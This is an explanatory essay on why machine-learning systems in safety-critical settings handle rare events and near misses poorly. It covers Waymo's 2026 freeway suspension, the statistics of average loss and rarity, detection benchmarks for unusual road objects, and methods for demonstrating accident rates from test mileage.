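# Rare Events and Near Misses in Training Safety-Critical AI

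## What rare events and near misses are, and why the data are missing

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, ventilators and train brakes among them. Engineers increasingly use machine learning in these systems, meaning software that learns its behaviour from examples. Those examples come mostly from ordinary operation, but much of the danger lies in unusual situations that supply few examples or none. Two kinds of event therefore matter out of proportion to their number. Rare events make up a very small share of operation, and near misses are events that could have become accidents but ended without harm.

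### Waymo's freeway ban

In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had an excellent average safety record but a serious problem with one unusual situation. Through June its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo says they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing.

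A second incident influenced the decision. On 6 November the highway patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280, a routine manoeuvre in which patrol cars slow and hold traffic while a crew clears debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitating, and falling back into line after officers closed the gap.

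The DMV's main complaint, in a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026), was "recurring incursions" into zones where construction crews were present, after restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents in May. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, and by November its cars were entering closures again. It then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which was five of its 13 operating areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

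Both records can be true, partly because the 82 percent figure covers only surface streets. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The figure also counts only crashes, so a car that drives into a closed lane and out again without touching anything isn't included. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. If all 13 of the spring incidents had injured someone and been counted, the reduction would have fallen only from 82 percent to 81.

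The average still reflects a real reduction of some 840 injury crashes. Part of the comparison is an estimate, because people never report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police and Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. But Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and their rate is also 82 percent lower. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua he had a different doubt, because the software and vehicles keep changing and many of the miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

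Waymo also argues that its cars drive enough to regularly meet hard situations, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, and that its crash rate could not be so low if they handled these situations badly. This is persuasive for situations that recur often and cause a crash when a car mishandles them. But a low crash rate is weak evidence of how well the cars handle a lane closure that they can enter repeatedly without hitting anybody.

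### Rare, dangerous, or both

Rarity and danger are separate properties. A penny-farthing on a cycle path is a rare sight, but a car that stays in its lane will pass the rider safely however its software classifies the bicycle.

Conversely, a dangerous event can be a rare combination of common things. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Academies, drawing on the federal investigation, report that the vehicle's perception system switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed braking. Pedestrians, bicycles and darkness are all familiar to drivers, but a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road is much less so. If three independent conditions are each present for one percent of driving time, all three coincide for only one millionth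 of it. A training set can therefore contain thousands of examples of each condition but hardly any of all three together.

An edge case is an unusual situation, or a combination of ordinary conditions, that a system's designers may not have prepared it to handle. What counts as an edge case depends on the system: a traffic break is routine for the highway patrol but evidently was not for the car on Interstate 280. The Burlingame entries were near misses in the sense used here, because a car inside an active closure can reach the people working there. A crash count does not record how close the cars came to the nearest worker.

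The long tail means the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together not negligible. The name comes from a graph in which a few common situations form a tall peak at one end and the rest trail away in a long, low line. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complain that the field uses the phrase without a clear definition, usually for the seemingly endless improbable but dangerous scenarios that remain after millions of miles of testing. Waymo's recalls, the formal notices by which a manufacturer corrects a safety defect, illustrate the variety. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six by June 2026. Besides construction zones, they concerned flooded roads, stopped school buses, vehicles under tow, and low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles. These problems differ enough that correcting how the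 cars handle flooded roads does not correct how they handle school buses.

The training distribution is the mix of situations a model learned from, including how often each occurred. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which a system's designers intend it to operate and its regulators permit it to. A motorway assistant's domain might be dry motorways in daylight. Waymo's domain in Northern California is defined partly by geography. The California Public Utilities Commission has published a map of the larger area that the DMV approved in November 2025.

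The domain in which a system is allowed to operate may not match its training distribution. A car permitted to drive on freeways will encounter roadworks, police manoeuvres and debris, even if its training data contains few examples of them.

### What training rewards

Unlike conventional software, which follows rules a programmer wrote, a learned component gets its behaviour from examples. People have often labelled these examples, for instance by drawing a box round each pedestrian in a photograph of a street. The model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, it makes a prediction for each example, and a formula called the loss function scores how wrong the prediction was. The training program then changes the parameters slightly to lower the score, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The National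 Academies explain that training traditionally minimises the average loss over all the examples.

A plain average weights every example equally, so a situation's influence is proportional to how often it appears. If ten of 10,000 freeway scenes contain a closed lane, a model that classifies those ten wrongly and all the others correctly is 99.9 percent accurate. Real models' errors seldom divide this cleanly, but averaging favors accuracy in common situations, and the committee found that machine-learning methods do make more mistakes in less common ones.

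A conventional component has a written specification, and an engineer can add a line to it requiring the car to stop for a police roadblock. For a learned component, the training data are, in effect, the specification. If the data contain no roadblocks, they don't specify what the component should do at one, although it may still act sensibly by generalizing from other stopped traffic.

Researchers also judge by averages when they decide whether a model is good enough. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the National Academies committee, as saying that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, whereas safety-critical systems need error rates of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. His colleague Thomas Dietterich described this as the difference between average-case and worst-case accuracy.

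On ImageNet, a standard test in which a model names the object in a photograph, 5 percent error counts as excellent. That is 50 million times one in a billion, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because the first is a share of photographs and the second is a failure rate for a critical subsystem. A car records a pedestrian in many successive frames, usually with more than one kind of sensor, so a single misread image need not cause a failure. This protection is weakest when the object is unfamiliar, because the errors then share a cause and the model may misread the next frame too. The Tempe vehicle detected the pedestrian repeatedly but could not settle on a classification.

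Safety engineers regard very low accident rates as realistic. The National Academies cite a fatality risk in commercial jet travel of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The National Academies committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot close the gap between 95 percent and the safety target. It wants the surrounding system to be designed to handle perception errors, for instance by slowing the car when the model is uncertain or switching to a more reliable backup.

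### Three places where rare cases go missing

**Training data.** Dietterich told Frueh that organisations often collect training data as a side effect of ordinary business, outside the setting where the technology will be used. A vehicle fleet's data, for example, come from everyday trips. Liu and Feng argue that most driving data carry little information about safety, and that the amount a developer needs grows dramatically as the events of interest get rarer. In medicine, the mix of cases changes between institutions. The National Academies describe imaging systems that are trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in one that serves military veterans or a rural population. Conditions that were rare in the first hospital may be common in the second, and the error rate rises.

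Developers commonly test a model on examples drawn from the same source as its training data. If that source contains no lane closures, the test contains none either, and the model passes. The committee therefore wants a separate team to decide what the test data must cover.

Driving the finished system on real roads avoids that problem but requires enormous distances. Liu and Feng put the human rate at roughly one fatal event per 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number over 271.3 million miles is between two and three, and a fleet no safer than average would still have about a 7 percent chance of having none. Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because it lacks the miles for a statistically significant result. The return of the freeway problem in November also suggests a gap in testing, since Waymo had judged its cars ready for freeways again before they met closures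 they could not handle.

**Sharing.** Some cases are recorded, but outsiders never see them. US rules require operators of driverless cars to report crashes, including minor ones. If a car enters a closure and leaves without hitting anything, its sensors may have recorded the whole episode, but there is no crash to report. The Interstate 280 incident drew wide attention because someone in the first row of traffic filmed it. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, companies also need not disclose how many miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how often other companies' vehicles crash. Jonathan How of MIT, another member of the National Academies committee, has called for openness about safety incidents, including near misses.

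More data will fill these gaps only if it includes the missing events and reaches the developers who need it. Another million miles of ordinary driving may add no closures to the training set, and a closure that one company has recorded and learned from does not help a competitor that never sees the recording.

### Why driving has the most evidence

Despite these gaps, road driving is better documented than the other fields where engineers are trying machine learning. Cars crash often enough to provide data for calculating a rate, while reactor meltdowns, though far worse, are so rare that they provide little. Driving also has a natural unit of exposure, the mile, and decades of police records that provide a human crash rate for comparison.

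According to the National Academies, regulators have received more than 3,000 crash reports since the federal reporting requirement began in 2021. The California State Assembly reports that permit holders in the state logged more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, of which 4.192 million were driverless. Waymo publishes its mileage and crash lists for download, so other researchers can check its calculations.

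Much of this evidence comes from one company, Waymo, which operates in a handful of mostly warm American cities. Waymo notes that neither its own miles nor the human-driven miles it compares them with include appreciable snowfall.

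## Why training on common cases leaves rare ones poorly learned

Rare cases can be present in a training set and still have little effect on what the model learns. For example, if Waymo added every freeway closure its cars have encountered to its training data, the next model might still handle closures badly. Rare cases can have little effect for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

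### Average loss

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo measured how much driving is unusual. They searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for situations such as construction zones, debris, special vehicles and cars cutting in. Their automatic filters selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers kept roughly 30 percent of that selection, leaving 0.03 percent of the driving.

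In a test of one million scenes in those proportions, a model that fails all 300 unusual scenes and makes no other mistakes still scores 99.97 percent. A second model that handles every unusual scene but gets one ordinary scene in a thousand wrong makes about 1,000 mistakes and scores 99.90 percent. Anyone choosing by average accuracy would pick the first model, which is the wrong choice if the second model's mistakes are mostly harmless, such as calling a van a truck.

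The loss that training minimises is more sensitive than a count of right and wrong answers. A common version is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If that probability is 0.99 in ordinary scenes and 0.001 in unusual ones, the loss is about 0.01 for each ordinary scene and 6.9 for each unusual one. Unusual scenes that make up 0.03 percent of the data then supply about 17 percent of the total loss, so improving the model's answers on them would still lower the loss. A large network can often fit both groups. Averaging the loss over all scenes leaves the rare group poorly learned mainly when the network is too small, training is too short, or the inputs don't contain enough information to tell the cases apart.

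A dataset has class imbalance when some categories have far more examples than others. The usual remedies give rare categories more weight or repeat their examples. Liu and Feng say that the imbalance in safety-critical driving perception often exceeds a million to one, and that existing methods usually handle less than a thousand to one. Weighting also adds no variety, so if the data contain only one overturned lorry, giving it a large weight mostly teaches the model about that particular lorry.

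### Errors of unequal cost

A plain average also counts a trivial error and a lethal one equally. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in air traffic control. They gave eight language models 500 real instructions from controllers to pilots and asked them to extract the actions and details in each, such as the aircraft's call sign, its new altitude, and any condition on when to act.

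The conventional score, F1, combines the share of details the model found with the share of its answers that were right, and it counts every detail equally. The alternative score weights each detail using severity ratings from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India. It then takes a weighted geometric mean, in which a found detail counts as 1 and a missed one as 0.00001. If the altitude carries 32 percent of an instruction's weight, missing only the altitude lowers the score to 0.00001 to the power 0.32, or about 0.025, while an ordinary weighted average would still be 0.68. In the study's example, a model that turns "flight level 240" into 250, an error of 1,000 feet, scores 0.02 on the geometric measure.

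Without extra instructions or examples, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 did best of the eight models, scoring 0.737 on F1 and 0.541 on the geometric measure. The small open model qwen3-8b scored 0.308 and 0.109. The gaps between the two measures are limited evidence, because a geometric mean can never exceed the ordinary mean of the same numbers. The difference in how the two measures rank models is stronger evidence. An older OpenAI model, gpt-5.1, scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on F1 (0.720 to 0.667) but lower on the geometric measure (0.451 to 0.487). Controllers also rated 200 outputs for acceptability, and their ratings correlated more closely with the geometric score (0.68) than with F1 (0.44).

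In a second task, the models judged 1,000 pilot readbacks, in which pilots repeat an instruction to confirm it. The researchers had planted errors in 700 of them. Gpt-4o-mini rated the risk too low in 45.9 percent of readbacks and qwen-plus in 4.9 percent, although the two models had almost the same geometric score on the first task.

Rarity does not explain most of these errors. Conditions such as "after passing RIVER" appear in 53 percent of the instructions, yet four of the models, given no examples or rules, recovered only 19 percent of these conditions exactly. Some errors were in format. For example, many outputs kept the heading number but put it in the wrong phrase.

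One comparison isolates the effect of the average loss. Chang and colleagues further trained two versions of qwen3-8b, one with an ordinary average loss and one with extra weight on altitudes, headings, runways and call signs. The ordinary version recovered everything required in 39.6 percent of instructions, and the weighted version did so in 58.4 percent. The weighted version also had the higher F1, so in this case the extra weight on critical details did not reduce accuracy elsewhere.

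### Noisy learning signals

Training adjusts a model by means of a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and strength of the push on each parameter. No program can compute the average gradient over all possible driving, so it estimates one from a sample. Liu and Feng proved a theorem about how rare events affect that estimate, and named the problem the curse of rarity. It uses these symbols:

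- X is one training example, drawn at random from the training distribution P.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, and f_θ(X) is the model's score on X.
- Y is the gradient of f_θ(X), and Y_k is its push on parameter number k.
- μ is the average of Y over the whole distribution, which is what training needs to know.
- B is the set of rare, safety-critical events, A is everything else, and p is the probability of B.
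- n is the number of examples drawn.

The full estimate of μ is the average of Y over all n examples. The filtered estimate replaces Y with zero for every ordinary example but still divides the sum by n.

The theorem assumes that the pushes from ordinary examples average to zero (the cancelling assumption), so E[Y·1_A] = 0, where E means the average over P and 1_A equals 1 for ordinary examples and 0 for others. It also assumes that squared pushes are as large on average in rare events as in all the data (the equal-size assumption), so E[Y_k²·1_B] = p·E[Y_k²]. Under these assumptions, the full and filtered estimates are both right on average, but the full estimate's variance is at least 1/p times the filtered estimate's.

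Liu and Feng's proof starts from the variance of the filtered estimate, which is (E[Y_k²·1_B] − μ_k²)/n. Under the equal-size assumption, this equals (p·E[Y_k²] − μ_k²)/n. Since p is at most 1, this is no more than p·(E[Y_k²] − μ_k²)/n, which is p times the variance of the full estimate.

They describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, which sounds more alarming than it is because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. They define it as r = −log₁₀ p, so an event with a probability of one in a million has a rarity of 6. The factor in the theorem is 10 to the power r, which equals 1/p, so making an event a tenth as likely multiplies the factor by ten.

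The variance of an estimate has to be judged against the size of the quantity being estimated. Let m be the average push on parameter k in a rare event. Because the ordinary pushes cancel, the true average μ_k is only pm. The average of a squared quantity is never less than the square of its average, so squared pushes in rare events average at least m². By the equal-size assumption, the same holds for all the data. The typical error of the full estimate is therefore at least about m/√n, and dividing by pm gives a relative error of at least about 1/(p√n). In the filtered estimate, only a fraction p of the examples contributes, so the typical error is at least about m√(p/n) and the relative error is at least about 1/√(np).

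For an event with a probability of one in a million, the smallest errors the assumptions allow are:

| Examples drawn | Rare events expected | Relative error, all examples | Relative error, rare events only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 100,000% | 100% |
| 100 million | 100 | 10,000% | 10% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 1,000% | 1% |
| 100 trillion | 100 million | 10% | 0.01% |

Filtering removes a great deal of noise, but it cannot produce rare events. A developer still needs about a million draws to expect one, and even then has a 37 percent chance of getting none. Liu and Feng point out that the problem gets worse as driving systems become safer, because a safer system produces fewer of the events it needs to learn from.

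Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly. The assumption that the effects of ordinary cases cancel out fits their earlier work, in which they trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres around an automated car, because such vehicles learn almost nothing from moments without danger. It fits a perception model much less well, especially early in training, when ordinary pictures consistently move the parameters towards recognising roads and vehicles. Discarding those pictures would bias the filtered estimate. The assumption becomes more plausible once the model has learned the ordinary cases.

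The equal-size assumption, by contrast, is plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are random and the model is equally wrong about everything. It becomes less plausible later, as the model gets ordinary examples right and their pushes shrink. The full millionfold penalty requires both assumptions to hold at once, and in ordinary training they tend to hold at different times.

The penalty assumes that all pushes are the same size, and it shrinks quickly as ordinary pushes become smaller than rare ones. If ordinary pushes are a hundredth the size of rare ones, their squares are a ten-thousandth the size, and the variance ratio falls from a million to about 101. If they are a thousandth the size, the ratio falls to about 2. The noise can therefore largely disappear late in training, but rare examples are still scarce.

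An experiment at Waymo shows the effect of scarcity more directly, though it does not test the theorem. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues compared two vehicle detectors. People labelled all the training data for the first. For the second, people labelled 13 percent and an automatic system labelled the rest. The two performed about equally well in common cases. On rare large vehicles, the first had an average precision, a score that combines finding objects with avoiding false alarms, of 60.2 percent, and the second had 43.6 percent. The second did worse perhaps partly because the automatic system was itself worse at unusual vehicles.

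### Shortcuts

A model can also learn what researchers call a shortcut, a rule that works in common cases for the wrong reason. In everyday photographs, for example, cows mostly stand on grass, so a model can do well by recognising the grass.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset to measure the effect. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, and matched bird to background in 95 percent of the training images. Only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network classified every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3 percent, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0 percent.

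The network had a perfect training score, so it cannot have ignored the rare images. It could have memorised the 56 exceptions one by one while relying on the background for everything else. More training on those images would not necessarily change that, since the loss on them was already close to zero.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines a model that looks for a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, in chest X-rays. Most of the positive X-rays also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The probability that the model ranked a random positive image above a random negative one was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one, where 0.5 is guessing. Doctors may not yet have diagnosed the patients without a drain,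 so a warning would be most useful for them. These patients were a minority in the data but not extremely rare, so a model that relies on a shortcut, such as looking for the drain, can do harm even on moderately uncommon cases.

Driving models can also take a shortcut by assuming that the car will carry on as before. Xu and colleagues cite studies of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, in which a planner could score well by extrapolating the car's recent motion without using the camera images. This works because a car's present speed and direction usually predict roughly where it will be in two seconds. The prediction can fail when there is debris in the road, a lane is closed or a pedestrian steps out.

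### Imitation and accumulating errors

Many driving models learn by imitating recordings of human driving. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from the edge. If the model steers slightly wrong, it enters a position that the recordings rarely cover. Because it has had less training there, it makes a larger error, which takes it further from anything in the recordings.

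*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes how errors add up when a model imitates a demonstrator. Suppose the model has a chance ε of making an error at each step in situations like the demonstrator's. If it can always recover at once, the expected number of bad steps over T steps is about εT. If one error can spoil every later step, that number can grow in proportion to εT².

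Suppose a controller acts ten times a second during a ten-minute drive, for a total of 6,000 steps, and has a one in 10,000 chance of making an error at each step. If it recovers from each error within two seconds, it spends an average of about 12 steps off course. If it never recovers, the average is about 1,500 steps, a quarter of the drive. Real drives fall between the two, but a test on the demonstrator's own recordings would show the same 0.01 percent error rate for both controllers.

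The researchers tested the idea in a racing game, on a track from which the kart could fall. A controller that learned only from an expert's laps did not improve as they added more laps, because the laps were all much alike and contained no recoveries. Another controller learned from the expert's correct steering for situations it had got itself into, which supplied the useful examples that were rare in expert driving. After 15 rounds of this training, the kart no longer fell off.

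This also limits what a test on recorded data can show. Xu and colleagues ask human raters to score possible five-second paths at a critical moment, then measure how closely a model's plan matches the paths the raters preferred. This is a sensible way to test one decision, but the recording doesn't change in response to the model's plan, so the test can't show how the model would handle the consequences.

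### Training runs that differ only on rare cases

Several models can fit the common cases equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Training begins with random parameters and takes examples in random order, so repeating it with the same data and settings gives a slightly different model each time.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random choices made in training. Their accuracy on the standard ImageNet test was almost identical, with a mean of 75.9 percent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, accuracy averaged 19.7 percent and varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

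The experiment shows that an ordinary test can fail to distinguish a better model from a worse one. A developer who retrains a system and gets the same average score therefore cannot assume that its behaviour in rare cases is unchanged, because the random starting point may determine what the system does in situations the data don't settle. The experiment used pixelated photographs as a laboratory stand-in for unusual inputs, so it doesn't show how much driving models vary at roadworks.

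### Unusual objects on the road

Several of these causes operate together in object detection, where a model must draw a box around each relevant object in a camera image. In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 1,500 scenes from Germany, Singapore and China, containing 5,937 unusual objects that could obstruct a car, including dogs, strollers and unfamiliar-looking cyclists. They then tested detectors that other researchers had designed for ordinary driving.

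Mean average recall is the share of marked objects that a detector finds, averaged over a range of requirements for how closely its box must fit. The best detector reached 12.8 percent on this measure, compared with 40.4 percent on test data from the dataset it was trained on.

Unfamiliar kinds of object account for only part of that drop. Within CODA, the best detector found 27.5 percent of ordinary objects, such as pedestrians and vehicles, and 9.7 percent of the others. The drop on ordinary objects probably came partly from differences in country and camera, and partly from how the data was selected. For about 70 percent of the scenes, the researchers had used an existing detector to remove objects it could already recognise.

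Most of CODA's objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, which are also not rare on real roads. They were unusual in that the common datasets had no label for many of them. A detector is normally trained to treat everything unlabelled as background, so each unlabelled cone in the training images teaches it to ignore cones. Training on thousands of them could therefore make the detector worse at reporting cones.

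Later detectors have exceeded the 12.8 percent figure. *Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts* (2024) introduced VL-SAM, which combines a model that describes images in words with one that outlines objects. VL-SAM reached 40.1 percent on CODA with no training on driving data, and 90.1 percent when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by only half. *Multimodal-Enhanced Objectness Learner for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving* reports 76.6 percent for a detector trained with 5,100 labelled images.

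Scores from different papers are hard to compare, however. The VL-SAM paper reports 12.6 percent recall on CODA for Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, while *MR-MLLM* (2024) reports 55.1 percent for a model of the same name. A gap that large probably comes from differences in the test procedure or the model version. Recall on CODA has clearly risen, but we cannot tell from these papers by how much.

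### Does broad pretraining solve the problem?

VL-SAM's result supports an important objection to the argument above, which is that a model trained on billions of images and pages of text may have seen overturned lorries and escaped horses many times, even if no driving dataset contains one. Liu and Feng themselves list such models among the possible answers to the curse of rarity. They note that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours because they bring other knowledge and can reason about what they see.

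The most direct test is *OpenAD* (NeurIPS 2025). Xia, Li and colleagues marked 6,597 unusual objects in 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets, and compared broadly pretrained detectors with detectors trained only on nuScenes. For a detection to count as correct, the detector had to locate the object and name it closely enough.

On kinds of object absent from the nuScenes training data, the driving detectors' average recall was between 0 and 0.09 percent. Recall near zero follows almost by definition, because a detector with a fixed list of names cannot name something outside the list. The broadly pretrained detectors reached between 1 and 10 percent, still far below what a car needs. On familiar kinds in nuScenes scenes, they scored at best 21.4 percent, against 45.4 percent for the driving detectors. When Xia and colleagues merged the predictions of one detector of each type, the pair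 scored 46.7 percent on familiar kinds and 10.1 percent on unfamiliar ones.

Much of the remaining difficulty seems to be in naming objects correctly. *OV3D-Bench* (2026) tested seven detectors that accept any category name and estimate an object's 3D position from a single camera. They located objects well but often labelled them as something similar. The wrong label may not matter if the car only needs to avoid an obstacle. It matters more when the car must predict whether the object will move, which requires telling a dog from a bag of rubbish.

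Models also recognize some words better than others. In *SearchAD* (2026), Grounding DINO was good at finding dogs, horses, hydrants and strollers in driving images. When prompted with "rollator" (a wheeled walking frame), it often missed the walking frame and picked out a car instead. The prompt "A person walking with their rollator" worked best. Broad training data also have a long tail, which may include the equipment of vulnerable road users.

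*Fail2Drive* (2026) tests complete driving models, not just their ability to find objects, in a simulator where their actions affect what happens next. It pairs each unusual route, such as one where an animal crosses or the road is fully blocked, with an ordinary route at the same place. This separates the effect of the unusual element from the difficulty of the location.

*BLUE* (2026) reports results for several systems. TCP, a camera-based model from 2022, completed 39.1 percent of the ordinary routes and 31.4 percent of the unusual ones. Two newer models that combine vision, language and action, SimLingo and BLUE, completed 55 and 59 percent of the unusual routes. That is a large improvement on TCP, but pretraining may not explain all of it because the newer models differ from TCP in other ways too, and they still failed more than 40 percent of the unusual routes. A planner with hand-written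 rules completed 97.0 percent of the ordinary routes and 95.3 percent of the unusual ones. It got the position of everything directly from the simulator, so it did not have to recognise anything. The unusual routes are evidently drivable, and the camera-based models fail because their perception, judgement or both are inadequate.

These measurements answer part of the objection. Broad pretraining helps with cases that driving data lack, and the gains since 2022 are substantial. None of the driving results comes from the strongest general models of late 2026, which may well do better. But a model on board a car also has to respond in a fraction of a second. The VL-SAM paper lists the method's two main defects as slow operation and sometimes reporting objects that are not there.

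## What near misses reveal about the rate of accidents

A developer can measure how often a system kills people by deploying it and counting the deaths. For a reasonably safe system, this takes so long that analysts look for something more common to count. Near misses are the obvious candidate, but estimating the number of accidents from them requires assumptions that are hard to check.

### Counting without near misses

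Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability F of a death, and that no mile affects another. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. The largest F that gives a clean record at least a 5 percent chance satisfies (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − F) ≈ −2.996, and for small F, ln(1 − F) is approximately −F, so F is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n when n trials produce no failures.

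*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, applied the same formula to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of covering that distance without a death. If the cars did so, the probability that they are at least as safe as human drivers would also depend on what one believed beforehand, so it would not necessarily be 95 percent.

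If one death occurs during the test, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs 435 million miles. After two deaths, the bound is about 6.3/n, and the claim needs 578 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet must drive 8.8 billion miles, with 96 expected deaths, to estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent. It must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating a 20 percent improvement on human drivers.

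*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such figures rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters little for the 11 billion miles, because about 99 deaths would occur over that distance. It matters more for a much safer fleet, such as one with 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers. For that fleet, the same formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed with no deaths.

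Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo says its cars drive more than four million miles a week. At that pace, they would have gone from 271.3 million driverless miles at the end of June 2026 to 275 million in early July, but 8.8 billion miles would still take 42 years.

The 275-million-mile calculation requires that nobody died, so passing that mileage proves nothing by itself. The calculation also requires a rule for which deaths to count. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The national rate divides all deaths by the miles of all vehicles, so a death in a two-car collision counts once against the miles of both cars. Counting every such death against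 Waymo's miles alone would make an average fleet look worse than average. Waymo avoids this mismatch in its own comparisons by counting crashed vehicles on both sides of the comparison.

Measuring more common outcomes takes far less driving. Kalra and Paddock put reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so the rule of three requires only 3.9 million miles. Researchers can already compare ordinary crash rates directly. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers 4.06.

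### Changing the software during the count

The rule of three also assumes that the failure rate stays constant, but developers keep changing their software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only if the cars drove them on the same version. Even at four million miles a week, a single version would need about 69 weeks to collect 275 million miles. A developer that found a fault in the first week would have to leave it uncorrected for more than a year or restart the count.

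Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, look for a way to keep counting earlier miles as partial evidence. They use Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior belief and revises it as evidence arrives. The analyst states only as much prior belief as the evidence can justify, and the method then assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with that belief.

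For example, suppose engineers are 90 percent confident, from the design and earlier checks, that their car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The least favourable assumption for the other 10 percent is that the car is very slightly worse than a human driver, because that possibility takes the most clean miles to rule out. The odds in the car's favour then start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 percent confidence, which takes 69 million clean miles. If the engineers start with only 10 percent confidence, they need 476 million. The reduction in miles comes entirely from the prior belief, so the strength of the argument depends on the evidence for that belief.

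Suppose the developer updates the software after those 69 million miles. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If it is 99 percent confident, it needs another 19 million, and if it is 80 percent confident, another 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the 90 percent confidence applied to the old version, and the developer believes only that the new one is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the result with a fresh assessment, which is the better option if the engineers can justify 90 percent confidence in the new version directly.

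They also describe a case for treating the rate as constant despite updates. A car may have a simple backup system that limits the harm from errors in the learned software, for example by bringing the car safely to a stop. If the backup does not change and catches most errors, the overall rate may change little. A developer would have to show that the backup also works for the new version's errors. For example, a backup that responds to obstacles may not keep the car out of a lane that is closed but empty.

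Miles may also not be independent. A fleet that drives the same streets every day gathers less information than it would from the same number of independent miles. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that in some scenarios a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. One explanation is that a perfect record may come from tests that kept repeating much the same situation.

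### Measuring how close an encounter came

*Driving Risk Assessment Based on High-frequency, High-resolution Telematics Data* (Guo, Qian and Shi, 2022) estimates that an individual driver has a fatal crash about once in 5,000 years and a police-reportable crash about once in 30 years. Near misses are much more common, but to use them, an analyst needs to measure how close each one came to a crash.

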